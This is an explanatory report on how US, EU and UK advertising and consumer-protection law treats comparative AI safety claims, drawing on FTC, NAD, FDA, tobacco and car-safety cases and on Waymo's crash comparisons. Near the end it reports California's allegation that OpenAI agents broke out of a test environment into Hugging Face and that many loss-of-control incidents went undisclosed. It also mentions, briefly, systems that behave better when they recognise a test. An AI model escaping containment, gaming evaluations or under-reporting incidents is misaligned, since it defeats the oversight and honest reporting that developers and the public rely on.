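US companies can sue their rivals for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, but consumers can't. According to Kilpatrick Stockton's *Advertising Basics*, the false or misleading statement must matter to buyers, and the plaintiff must show that it has hurt, or is likely to hurt, the plaintiff's sales or reputation.

The FTC can win a case by showing that the advertiser lacked adequate evidence, but a competitor that sues usually has to prove that the claim is false or misleading. A competitor that complained only that the advertiser's test was small would therefore lose.

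Claims that tests prove something are an exception. In 1992 the motor oil maker Castrol sued Quaker State, which had advertised that tests proved its oil protected engines better at start-up. The tests showed that Quaker State's oil reached engine parts faster, but not that it reduced wear. Castrol won by showing that the tests didn't support the claim, and didn't have to prove that its own oil was as good. A developer that says tests prove its model is safer could lose in the same way if its grader misread one model's refusals, or if it gave the rival more attempts per request.

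Leading AI developers are well placed to bring such cases because they have the staff and computers to rerun a comparison on both products. They have less reason to challenge a competitor's claim that its new model is safer than its old one. They would still have to show that they lost sales or goodwill because of the claim, which is harder when the claim doesn't mention their products.

### Objective and verifiable comparisons in the EU and UK

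EU Directive 2006/114 sets conditions for advertisements that identify a competitor or its product, directly or by implication. The comparison must not mislead, must cover products that meet the same needs, and must objectively compare features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative". Courts and authorities can require the advertiser to produce evidence that its factual claims are accurate.

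The requirement that a comparison be "representative" limits cherry-picking. A developer that beat a rival in one harm category out of ten couldn't fairly present that category as a measure of overall safety. The requirement that it be "verifiable" could matter even more. In *Lidl Belgium* (2006), a case about supermarket prices, the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertiser who omits the details of a comparison from an advertisement must say where and how people can readily examine them. People who lack the skill to check the details themselves must be able to have someone else do it.

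Many AI safety tests would have difficulty meeting this rule because developers keep their prompts secret, often for good reasons. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 4.5 with rival models comes closer to meeting it because it used the open-source toolkit Petri. A developer with secret prompts might satisfy the rule by letting a qualified outsider inspect them, but no court seems to have decided whether that is enough for an AI model.

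The UK kept the same conditions in its 2008 regulations on misleading marketing. The country's Advertising Standards Authority, which the advertising industry funds, applies similar rules through its own code and expects advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. In both places, the conditions cover only comparisons with competitors, so a developer's comparison with its own previous model is subject only to the general ban on misleading advertising.

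### Workado's 98%

The FTC has applied its substantiation rule to claims about AI performance. Workado sold a tool for detecting text written by AI, and claimed it was more than 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC alleged that the underlying model could classify only academic writing well, whereas Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. In testing, the model was about 53% accurate on non-academic text.

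If the allegation is right, the problem was the kind of text tested more than the amount. The 98% was supposed to describe the text customers would submit, and testing more academic essays wouldn't have made it accurate for marketing copy. A developer would make the same mistake by measuring a model's violation rate with a system prompt and using that rate to advertise the model without one.

It is unclear what the 53% measures. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) reports that an FTC official said the product did "no better than a coin toss", which is fair if 53% was the tool's accuracy on an even mix of human and AI text. But the FTC's own notice describes it as accuracy on "non-academic AI-generated text", which suggests that it may be the share of AI text that the tool caught. A tool that caught 53% of AI text and wrongly flagged only 5% of human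 text would be right 74% of the time on an even mix. That would still be far below 98%, so the FTC's main point would hold. Workado settled, so no court examined the 53% or the 98%.

The FTC (2025) approved the final order in August. Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims aren't misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The proposed order required the evidence to be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Workado must also keep the evidence, notify eligible customers and report to the FTC on its compliance. The proposed order also required Workado, within a day of making a claim, to post a statement describing its evidence on any of its web pages about the product. This requirement would be useful for AI safety claims too.

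Workado paid nothing in the settlement, but each future violation can cost it up to $53,088. A penalty of that size would matter less to a large developer than the publicity, unless the FTC counted many violations.

### Other FTC cases on AI performance

Some of the FTC's other AI cases involved comparisons. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. Evolv sold AI security scanners to schools and other venues. The FTC alleged that Evolv had misrepresented how well the scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects, and how they compared with ordinary metal detectors.

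The FTC's case against IntelliVision is the most relevant statistically. The company claimed that its face recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias", and the FTC alleged that it lacked the evidence. Zero bias is an equivalence claim with a margin of zero, which no finite test can prove. The company could have defended a claim that error rates differed by less than a stated amount if it had tested enough faces from each group.

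The FTC has continued enforcement under the current administration. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) counts more than a dozen FTC cases in 2025 about exaggerated or invented AI capabilities. Many involved claims made to businesses, so a developer can't assume that a misleading comparison is acceptable just because its readers are corporate buyers who could have checked the methods.

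None of these cases concerned a claim that one large language model was safer than another. The cases against Workado, DoNotPay and IntelliVision ended in settlements, which show what the FTC was prepared to allege but don't bind courts in later cases. The FTC may now have to go to court more often, because the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled in March 2026 that the agency couldn't try a deceptive advertising claim against the software company Intuit before its own administrative judge.

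### What NAD asks about AI products

NAD's decisions contain more detailed reasoning about AI evidence than most FTC settlements do. They aren't legally binding, but companies usually follow them, and regulators and opposing lawyers can cite them.

The most useful NAD decision concerns CryAssist, a feature of some bassinets sold by Dorel that uses AI to "translate" a baby's cries. Kelley Drye's *NAD Decision Provides Guidance On Substantiating AI Claims* (2026) quotes NAD on what it examines: the data used to train the model, tests of how it performs on new data, and verification that the model works "in the product being sold". Dorel's evidence showed about 92% accuracy in distinguishing types of cry, within the range of 89% to 94% in existing research. Dorel also showed that accuracy held after it built the technology into the bassinets. NAD found the claim supported, but Dorel had promised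 only to tell parents that a baby "might be" sleepy, fussy, gassy, agitated or hungry.

Most AI safety comparisons have trouble with the last of NAD's three checks. Anthropic used a preview version of Opus 4.5, and Fable 5.1 without some production safeguards. That may have been sensible for research, but under NAD's approach the developer would need to show that the results also hold for the products customers buy.

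The evidence was weaker in a December 2025 case about Horizon Brands' claim that its AI baby monitor could detect laughing and crying. In the company's internal tests, average accuracy was about 89% for laughing and 78% for crying. BBB National Programs (2025), which runs NAD, reports that NAD found the testing too limited and recommended that the company disclose the feature's limitations. A separate alert for babies crossing a "virtual fence" worked about 90% of the time in tests, but NAD said this didn't justify telling parents that the monitor could "ensure" a baby's safety. Similarly, a lower violation rate doesn't justify a developer's promise that children will be safe with its chatbot.

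A large dataset wasn't enough to support SafelyYou's claim that its AI system, which detects falls in care homes, was "proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs". The company had analysed over 143,000 falls in nearly 500 communities over five years, but had said in its own report that the data couldn't show causation. Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* (2026) explains that NAD rejected "proven" but accepted a claim that the system reduces falls by 40% "in the senior living communities we serve".

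The evidence doesn't seem to fully support the second claim. Limiting the claim to existing customers avoids assuming that other care homes would get the same benefit, but "reduces" still means that the system caused the drop. Communities that bought the system may have improved their care in other ways at the same time. NAD applied a looser standard here than a statistician would, so winning an advertising case doesn't show that a comparison is scientifically sound.

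NAD also separates what users feel from what a product does. Microsoft reported that 67% to 75% of people using its Copilot assistant said they were more productive. According to BBB National Programs' *Monthly Case Report Summary* (2025), NAD concluded that this showed users felt more productive but wasn't a good fit for an objective claim. A survey finding that users feel safer with a new model would have the same weakness.

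These reviews are becoming routine. Mon (2026), in *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims*, counted four AI inquiries that NAD opened on its own initiative in 12 months. In the fourth, Kami Vision had already stopped selling a fall detector it had advertised as 99% accurate. The company permanently dropped the claims, so NAD never assessed them.

### The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy that could affect how it interprets AI developers' general marketing. The *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) starts from the premise that AI companies have led consumers to expect the best output their systems can give. A company might therefore deceive consumers if it secretly trains its model to prioritize another objective, such as an ideological one. Honest mistakes caused by the technology's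 limits wouldn't count as deception, and a company could avoid liability by prominently disclosing its objectives.

PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the marketing cited by the FTC includes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". If general phrases like this can create enforceable expectations about accuracy, they could presumably create them about safety too. But the proposal sets no standard of proof for comparisons. If a developer openly explained its safety training but claimed without evidence that its model was safer than a rival's, the existing substantiation rule would still apply to that claim.

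Sayyed supports the principle that AI companies must be able to back up specific claims but objects that the FTC has treated slogans as promises. He argues that the FTC should show, company by company, what consumers think the marketing means. He also finds the proposal inconsistent, because it targets undisclosed ideological objectives but exempts some undisclosed safety refusals, although both can stop users from getting what they asked for. The exemption matters for safety comparisons because refusing more requests lowers a model's violation rate.

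The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), filed with eight other organisations, asks the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) also asks for withdrawal, raises free-speech objections and questions the agency's authority. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the assumption that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. Free Press (2026) contrasts the proposal with the FTC's earlier cases, which targeted specific false claims about AI products.

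Those earlier cases are a better model for safety comparisons, because each concerned the evidence a company had for a claim it had made. Comments on the proposal closed on 31 July, and the FTC had apparently not issued a final version by early December.

### Is a system card advertising?

Anthropic made its claim about Opus 4.5 in a system card. Whether advertising law applies to such a document depends partly on the First Amendment, which protects scientific and political speech strongly and truthful commercial speech less strongly. The amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech at all, as the court confirmed in POM's case.

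In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a condom maker's pamphlets that mixed promotion with information about sexually transmitted disease. It looked at whether the pamphlets were advertisements in form, whether they referred to a specific product and whether the company had an economic motive. No single feature was decisive, but together they supported treating the pamphlets as commercial speech, even though the pamphlets discussed an important public issue. A system card names a product its developer hopes to sell, but it doesn't look like an advertisement and often contains results that would put customers off, such as Anthropic's reports of regressions. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether a system card is commercial speech.

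The same document can be fully protected speech or advertising, depending on how a company uses it. In *Gordon & Breach v. American Institute of Physics* (1994), a publisher sued over articles that ranked physics journals by value for money and put the defendants' own journals near the top. A federal court in New York held that the original articles had full free-speech protection, but that giving them to librarians to promote the journals could count as advertising. By the same reasoning, a chart in a system card on a research page might be fully protected, while the same chart in a sales presentation might not be.

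Research papers have more protection, even when the seller paid for them. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a drug maker sued over an article that compared death rates among premature babies given its lung drug and a competitor's. The competitor had funded the research. The appeals court held that an article's conclusions aren't false advertising if they are based on non-fraudulent data, the article describes its methods accurately, and scientists genuinely disagree about the subject. The court also rejected the claims over promotional material that accurately repeated the article's findings.

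Another appeals court was stricter in *Eastman Chemical v. PlastiPure* (2014). PlastiPure had told customers that a rival's plastic could release chemicals that act like oestrogen, and argued that this was a question for scientists to debate. The court upheld an order against the claims because PlastiPure had made them in marketing, without the full account of data and methods that a scientific article would give.

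These cases suggest that a developer has the most protection for a card that accurately describes its methods and data, and the least for a short claim of superiority in a launch announcement. That division is sensible, because developers would probably publish shorter cards with fewer unfavourable results if every sentence in a 200-page card carried the same legal risk as an advertisement. But a developer that writes "tests show" in an announcement and links to its card is relying on the card as substantiation. The FTC can then check whether the tests support the claim, even if the card isn't itself an advertisement.

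## How do other industries police the word "safer"?

General advertising law requires companies to have reasonable grounds for their claims. Drugs, tobacco and cars have more specific rules about claims of lower risk. There are no such rules for driverless cars, but Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published a comparison of injuries in real use, which AI developers so far have not done.

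### A "low-impact" contraceptive

US regulations forbid advertisements from suggesting that one prescription drug is safer than another "in some particular" unless substantial evidence shows that it is, which in drug law generally means adequate and well-controlled studies. LegalFix's *Prescription-drug advertisements* reproduces the rule, which also covers implied claims, such as those made by showing comparative test data. A company can make the claim if the FDA has approved it as part of the drug's labelling.

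In April 2025 the FDA objected to slides that Mayne Pharma had prepared for talks to health professionals about Nextstellis, a contraceptive pill. The slides called its oestrogen "low-impact" and "unique". The FDA took this to mean that Nextstellis was safer than other pills containing oestrogen, and knew of no data to support that. Its letter cited neighbouring parts of the same regulation, on misleading statements, but most of its objections were about evidence for a comparison:

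- Two slides compared the pill's effects on hormones and blood clotting with those of two other pills, and marked differences with *p* < 0.05. The study hadn't prespecified how large a difference would matter clinically, so the FDA treated the results as descriptive and the *p*-values as misleading.
- Neither of the papers cited for an advantage in liver metabolism and drug interactions had directly compared the two oestrogens.
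- Most of the evidence on breast tissue came from laboratory and animal studies.

The slide before the charts carried a warning that "no clinical inferences" should be made from them. The FDA said the warning didn't correct the misleading impression. The agency later closed the case because Mayne appeared to have addressed the violations. Such letters have become much more common. The FDA's drug-promotion office sent only five in 2024, according to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2026), but the agency sent more than 60 about consumer advertising at once in September 2025.

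Most of this reasoning applies to AI. A violation rate, like a clotting test, measures harm only indirectly. And a footnote saying that two companies' scores aren't comparable won't undo the impression a chart gives by putting them side by side.

The FDA has advantages that no AI regulator has, though. It has reviewed the trials behind each new drug, the drug's composition stays the same, and companies have to send the agency their promotional material. Trials that compare two drugs directly are expensive, so a rule requiring them keeps many companies from comparing their drugs with rivals' at all. That would be less of a problem for AI, where tests are much cheaper.

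### Nicotine pouches that needed permission

Tobacco companies once marketed cigarettes as "light" based on machine tests that measured less tar. Smokers who switched often inhaled more deeply or smoked more, so many of them got little or no benefit. In 2009 Congress banned such descriptions and other claims of reduced risk unless the FDA approves them first.

The company must show that the product, as people actually use it, will significantly reduce harm to individual tobacco users. It must also show that the product will benefit the health of the whole population, including people who don't use tobacco. An AI model that was safer per answer but attracted much more use could pass the first test and fail the second.

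Swedish Match applied in April 2024 to make a reduced-risk claim about 20 ZYN nicotine pouches. The FDA allowed the pouches to be sold in January 2025, but without any such claim. On 30 June 2026 the FDA (2026) approved one sentence, which begins "Using ZYN instead of cigarettes puts you at a lower risk of" and lists six diseases, including lung cancer and stroke.

The FDA's *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of MRTPAs* (2026) describes the evidence:

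| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| What is in the pouches? | Levels of 36 out of 42 harmful or potentially harmful substances were too low to quantify |
| What reaches the body? | In a 14-day study of 198 adults, pouch users had results similar to non-users' and consistently lower than smokers' |
| Do users get less disease? | Long-term studies of Swedish snus, an oral tobacco product |
| Do people understand the claim? | They understood that ZYN was less risky than smoking but not harmless, and that "instead of" meant switching completely |
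| Who will use it? | Some smokers switched completely; 1.7% of US middle and high school students used pouches in 2025 |

The evidence on individual risk is persuasive, even though the 14-day study wasn't randomised and ConsultantLive points out that there are no long-term disease data on ZYN itself. The FDA accepted the snus studies because people use the two products in similar ways and both contain low levels of harmful substances. The evidence that the claim will benefit the population is weaker. In the company's own study, seeing the claim didn't change tobacco users' intentions to use ZYN, and many people use pouches alongside other tobacco products. The permission lasts five years and requires follow-up studies, and the FDA can withdraw it if, for example, use by young people rises significantly.

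AI developers could copy the form of the claim, which names the reference product, how to use the new one and the harms it reduces. They could also test whether customers understand it. But the review took almost 27 months, and Anthropic went from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 in about six months. Relying on evidence from an earlier product is also riskier for AI. Toxicologists know much about which chemical differences between snus and pouches matter, but nobody can yet say with similar confidence which changes in a model's training are harmless.

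### Tesla's Model 3 and the five-star limit

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, gives new cars up to five stars based on crash tests and a rollover assessment. On 7 October 2018, Tesla wrote that its Model 3 had "the lowest probability of injury of all cars" the agency had ever tested. Two days later, according to Automotive Fleet, NHTSA said in a posted statement that it doesn't distinguish between cars beyond the five-star rating, so there is no "safest" car among those with five stars.

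The agency then sent Tesla a cease-and-desist letter. According to CBS News' *Feds Demanded Tesla To Stop Claiming Model 3 Safest Vehicle Ever Tested*, the agency said neither the frontal crash results nor the overall scores could show whether the Model 3 was safer than other five-star cars.

The main problem is weight. In the frontal test, a car hits a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour, which is roughly like hitting an identical car head-on. In a real collision between different cars, the lighter one undergoes a larger change in speed:

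change in speed of car 1 = closing speed × *m*₂ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two cars' weights. If a 3,000-pound car and a 4,500-pound car collide head-on at 35 miles per hour each, the lighter car's speed changes by 42 miles per hour and the heavier car's by 28. Two cars with identical frontal results can therefore protect their occupants very differently. NHTSA's *Government 5-Star Safety Ratings for Motor Vehicles Advertising and Communication Usage Guidelines* accordingly allow advertisers to compare frontal ratings or overall scores only between cars of the same body style and within 250 pounds of each other. Side and rollover ratings have no such limit.

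Tesla's ranking could also be partly due to chance. NHTSA normally crashes one car of each model in each test, so the results don't show how much a second car's result would differ.

Tesla replied that its statements were neither untrue nor misleading, and that buyers needed help telling cars apart because 40% of them now had five stars. Its complaint about the ratings was reasonable, but it didn't make the underlying numbers comparable. NHTSA referred the matter to the FTC. When the letters became public in August 2019, the claim was still on Tesla's website, and no public penalty seems to have followed. In an earlier dispute, NHTSA tightened its guidelines in 2013 after Tesla advertised a rating of 5.4 stars, as Claims Journal (2013) reported.

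NHTSA's guidelines would suit AI benchmarks well. The agency tells advertisers not to describe a rating with words such as "safest" or "best in class". If a manufacturer changes a car during the model year, advertisers should state that the revised rating covers only cars built after the change. The agency can put a "Buyer Alert" beside a misused rating or, in egregious cases, withdraw the rating. An organisation that runs an AI safety benchmark could adopt similar terms without a new law, but it would have to be willing to enforce them against its largest participants.

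### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes over that distance with an estimate of what human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads. It builds the estimate in four steps:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total miles driven for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways.
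2. It counts crashed vehicles, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two of the vehicles whose miles are in the total. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the first figure would make human drivers look over 40% safer than they were.
3. It raises the number of injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports to the police.
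4. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Chance can't explain the 82% reduction. Waymo's rate implies about 180 injury crashes, while the benchmark predicts over 1,000. An interval that accounts only for chance in Waymo's count runs from roughly 79% to 85%. The choice of benchmark matters more, but not enough to remove the gap. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, for example, the reduction would be about 74%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier Waymo study that found a similar reduction, 80%, after 7.1 million miles.

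The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. It takes a different approach to unreported crashes. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. After removing duplicates and incidents that didn't qualify, they had 736 crashes from several companies and judged only 22% clearly or possibly reportable.

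Waymo accounted for 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. For injury crashes, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 81%. Results varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. The researchers compared Waymo with human drivers across whole urban areas and didn't weight the benchmark towards the streets Waymo used most, which may partly explain the smaller gap in San Francisco. The study isn't completely independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage data.

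### What outside researchers dispute

For *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) interviewed several researchers who weren't convinced that robotaxis are safer. The IIHS study, which came six months later, partly addresses the complaint that nobody outside the industry had checked the results. Other objections concern what the comparison covers.

**Roads and drivers.** Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, objected that Waymo had driven mostly on slower urban streets. Excluding freeways from the benchmark helps, but the 82% figure then doesn't apply to freeways. It also doesn't cover snow, and Waymo couldn't adjust for the time of day. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figure compares Waymo with current traffic. A comparison with a careful, sober driver might give a very different result.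 Old cars explain little of the gap. In an insurance study that Waymo worked on, Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for recent models.

Waymo's cars drive about half of their California miles without passengers, so there are fewer people in the car to injure. But the injury count includes people outside the car, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The similar reduction in airbag deployments is good evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the difference in injuries.

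**Remote helpers.** Waymo's cars can ask people for guidance in confusing situations. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a safety claim should disclose what these helpers do. Their involvement doesn't invalidate a claim about the service customers use, but it matters for a claim about the software alone, just as external filters matter for a claim about an AI model alone.

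After about 127 million miles, Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes, though it wasn't directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, pointed out that this rate was higher than the national average of one death per 80 million miles. At the national rate, about 1.6 deaths would be expected over the distance Waymo had driven, and a count of two is compatible with a true expected number anywhere from about 0.2 to 7. The two rates are also calculated differently, because the national rate divides deaths by the miles of every vehicle, including both cars in a collision, while Waymo's counts only its own miles. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that clear comparisons will take about 2 billion miles.

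Koopman also thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major software changes, because a new version could be much more dangerous. Waymo combines data from all its software versions, which gives it a larger sample but could hide a recent decline in safety. The total is good evidence that the programme has reduced crashes per mile, but weaker evidence about how safe the next version will be.

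Safer trips could also lead to more driving. At Waymo's reported rates, more than five Waymo miles would have to replace each human-driven mile to produce as many injury crashes. Waymo therefore understates its case when it says that total mileage would have to rise by over 80% to cancel the benefit. The benefit is less certain if people take robotaxis instead of walking or using a train.

### Why injuries are better evidence than test scores

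Waymo has a close equivalent of an AI safety benchmark. It reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful, but they depend on the simulation and cover only crashes that human drivers had already had. A driverless car might avoid all of those and still cause new kinds of crashes, for example by stopping in the wrong place.

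Counting injuries on the road captures both. It also measures the complete product in the conditions where people use it, and no judge has to guess whether an action would have caused harm. A system can't improve its injury record by behaving better when it recognises a test. The count can still mislead if people report one side's crashes more often or if the two sides drive in different conditions, but outsiders can examine those problems using crash and mileage data.

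Crash records are available only after people have been exposed to the risk, so they can't replace tests before release. Waymo uses a separate safety assessment to decide whether new software is ready, and later checks that process against the crash record.

### The missing mileage for chatbots

Chatbots have no equivalent of the police report or the mileage total. The EU requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but no authority appears to collect matching figures on how much people use each model and for what. Without those figures, incident counts can be misleading. If model A has 60 reported incidents and model B has 30, but people used A three times as much, A has the lower incident rate.

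NHTSA requires driverless car companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo's main competitors don't publish enough mileage data for researchers to calculate their crash rates. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that reports collected for monitoring don't automatically support comparisons between AI systems. The reported events have to represent the harm the claim is about, and the amount of use, the conditions and the way incidents are recorded have to be comparable.

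Meeting those conditions is harder for chatbots because their harms are varied. An injury crash happens at a known time and place, and people usually know which vehicles were involved. A chatbot's bad advice may contribute to a suicide or a fraud weeks later, possibly without anyone making the connection. Each kind of harm would also need its own count.

Frequent updates also make it harder to compare one AI model with the next. Waymo can combine records from several years of software versions because it is comparing its whole programme with human drivers. A developer that says its new model is safer than its last one needs separate records for each, and may replace the new model before rare harms appear.

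AI developers already know how much people use their models, and OpenAI has measured how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved in real ChatGPT conversations. For harms that appear in the conversations themselves, a developer could randomly assign some users to the new model and others to the old one during the same weeks, then compare the rates of harm. The two groups of users would differ only by chance, which is an advantage over Waymo, because Waymo can't assume the same of its passengers and the human drivers in its benchmark.

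## What can regulators do about an unsupported safety claim?

In the United States, no authority has to approve a safety claim about a general-purpose AI model before the developer publishes it. Several agencies can act afterwards. The FTC can win a case by showing that the company lacked adequate evidence. Most of the other agencies have to show that the statement was false or misleading, which is harder when the developer holds all the test data.

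| Who acts | What they must show | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general, under consumer law | A statement or omission likely to mislead consumers | Court orders, repayment, and a penalty for each violation (up to $2,500 in California, or $10,000 in Florida if wilful) |
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
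| New York's attorney general, under the RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| The EU's AI Office | A breach of the AI Act, such as a misleading answer to a formal request | Fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and limits on the model or its withdrawal |
| The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A misleading statement that matters to investors | Penalties, surrender of profits, bans on executives |
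| Investors | The same, plus a loss | Damages |

### Dangerous products and misleading statements

The law treats making a dangerous chatbot and making misleading claims about a chatbot as separate wrongs, although one lawsuit often alleges both. A company can publish false test results for a chatbot that is fairly safe, or say nothing misleading about one that is dangerous.

In November 2026, four nonprofit groups brought a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that is mostly about danger. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes the companies' own warnings of catastrophe and adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The groups' argument depends on those warnings being true, unlike a deception case, which depends on a company's reassurances being false.

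According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that a chatbot isn't liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT can't be a defective product because it isn't a product. Neither defence would protect a misleading advertisement, because Florida's consumer law covers the advertising of services as well as goods.

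### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. According to Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026), the complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's phrase "Built with safety in mind", followed by the words "Not so."

Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) puts negligence and defective design in separate counts from deception. The test for deception is much like the FTC's, and the state says that OpenAI falsely assured the public that:

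- ChatGPT is safe to use, and safety is a core part of the company's mission
- ChatGPT can carry out complex tasks
- ChatGPT has human characteristics, which it implies by using "I" and emotional language
- ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing.

The statement about testing is the easiest of these to check. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, and spent one week on an evaluation that needed months. If that is right, the company had little basis for calling the testing adequate, even if the model was safe. The claim "built with safety in mind" is much harder to disprove, because a company can have safety in mind and still build something unsafe.

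None of the four assurances compares one model with another. Elsewhere, the complaint quotes OpenAI's claim that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance by a significant margin" on data science tasks. The complaint also argues that ChatGPT is unreliable, citing a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news about 45% of the time. OpenAI's claim and the study's finding could both be true, because the tasks are different. A state that wanted to challenge OpenAI's comparison with humans would have to examine the data science test.

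The Florida case has so far been mostly about which court should hear it. It had reached federal court by July, Breckenridge (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*. In September a federal judge sent it back to state court for lack of jurisdiction, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that Florida then asked for a temporary injunction, which would, among other things, bar OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy while the case continues.

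Eight more states sued OpenAI in October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Most of their allegations concern harm to children and vulnerable adults, but *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that they also accuse the company of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. It adds that all the allegations may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections. OpenAI replied that it had already built in safeguards for children. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company also said it wants policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

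California sued OpenAI on 16 November after a July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the suit's most specific allegation about disclosure, which is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

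Even if all 27 incidents are real, the public total could be misleading. A rival that had 40 such incidents, half as many as OpenAI, would look worse if it disclosed them all. But OpenAI's two figures may cover different dates or use different definitions of an incident, so the gap alone doesn't prove that the company hid anything.

According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. Being singled out is a fair complaint about enforcement, but it doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI's own statements were misleading. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether the statements in any of these cases were misleading.

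California's maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the total for a company like OpenAI would depend on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted each misleading communication as a violation and imposed $1,250 for each.

### Bans on misleading statements about catastrophe

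California also has a law for AI developers, SB 53, in force since January 2026. It prohibits frontier developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or their management of that risk. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers, and they also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework. Only large frontier developers face the law's penalties.

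The ban covers only claims about catastrophic risk, which is much narrower than what "safety" usually means. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The ban therefore covers a claim that a new model adds no danger of biological attack, but the state would have to use its ordinary consumer law to challenge a claim that the model gives teenagers safer advice.

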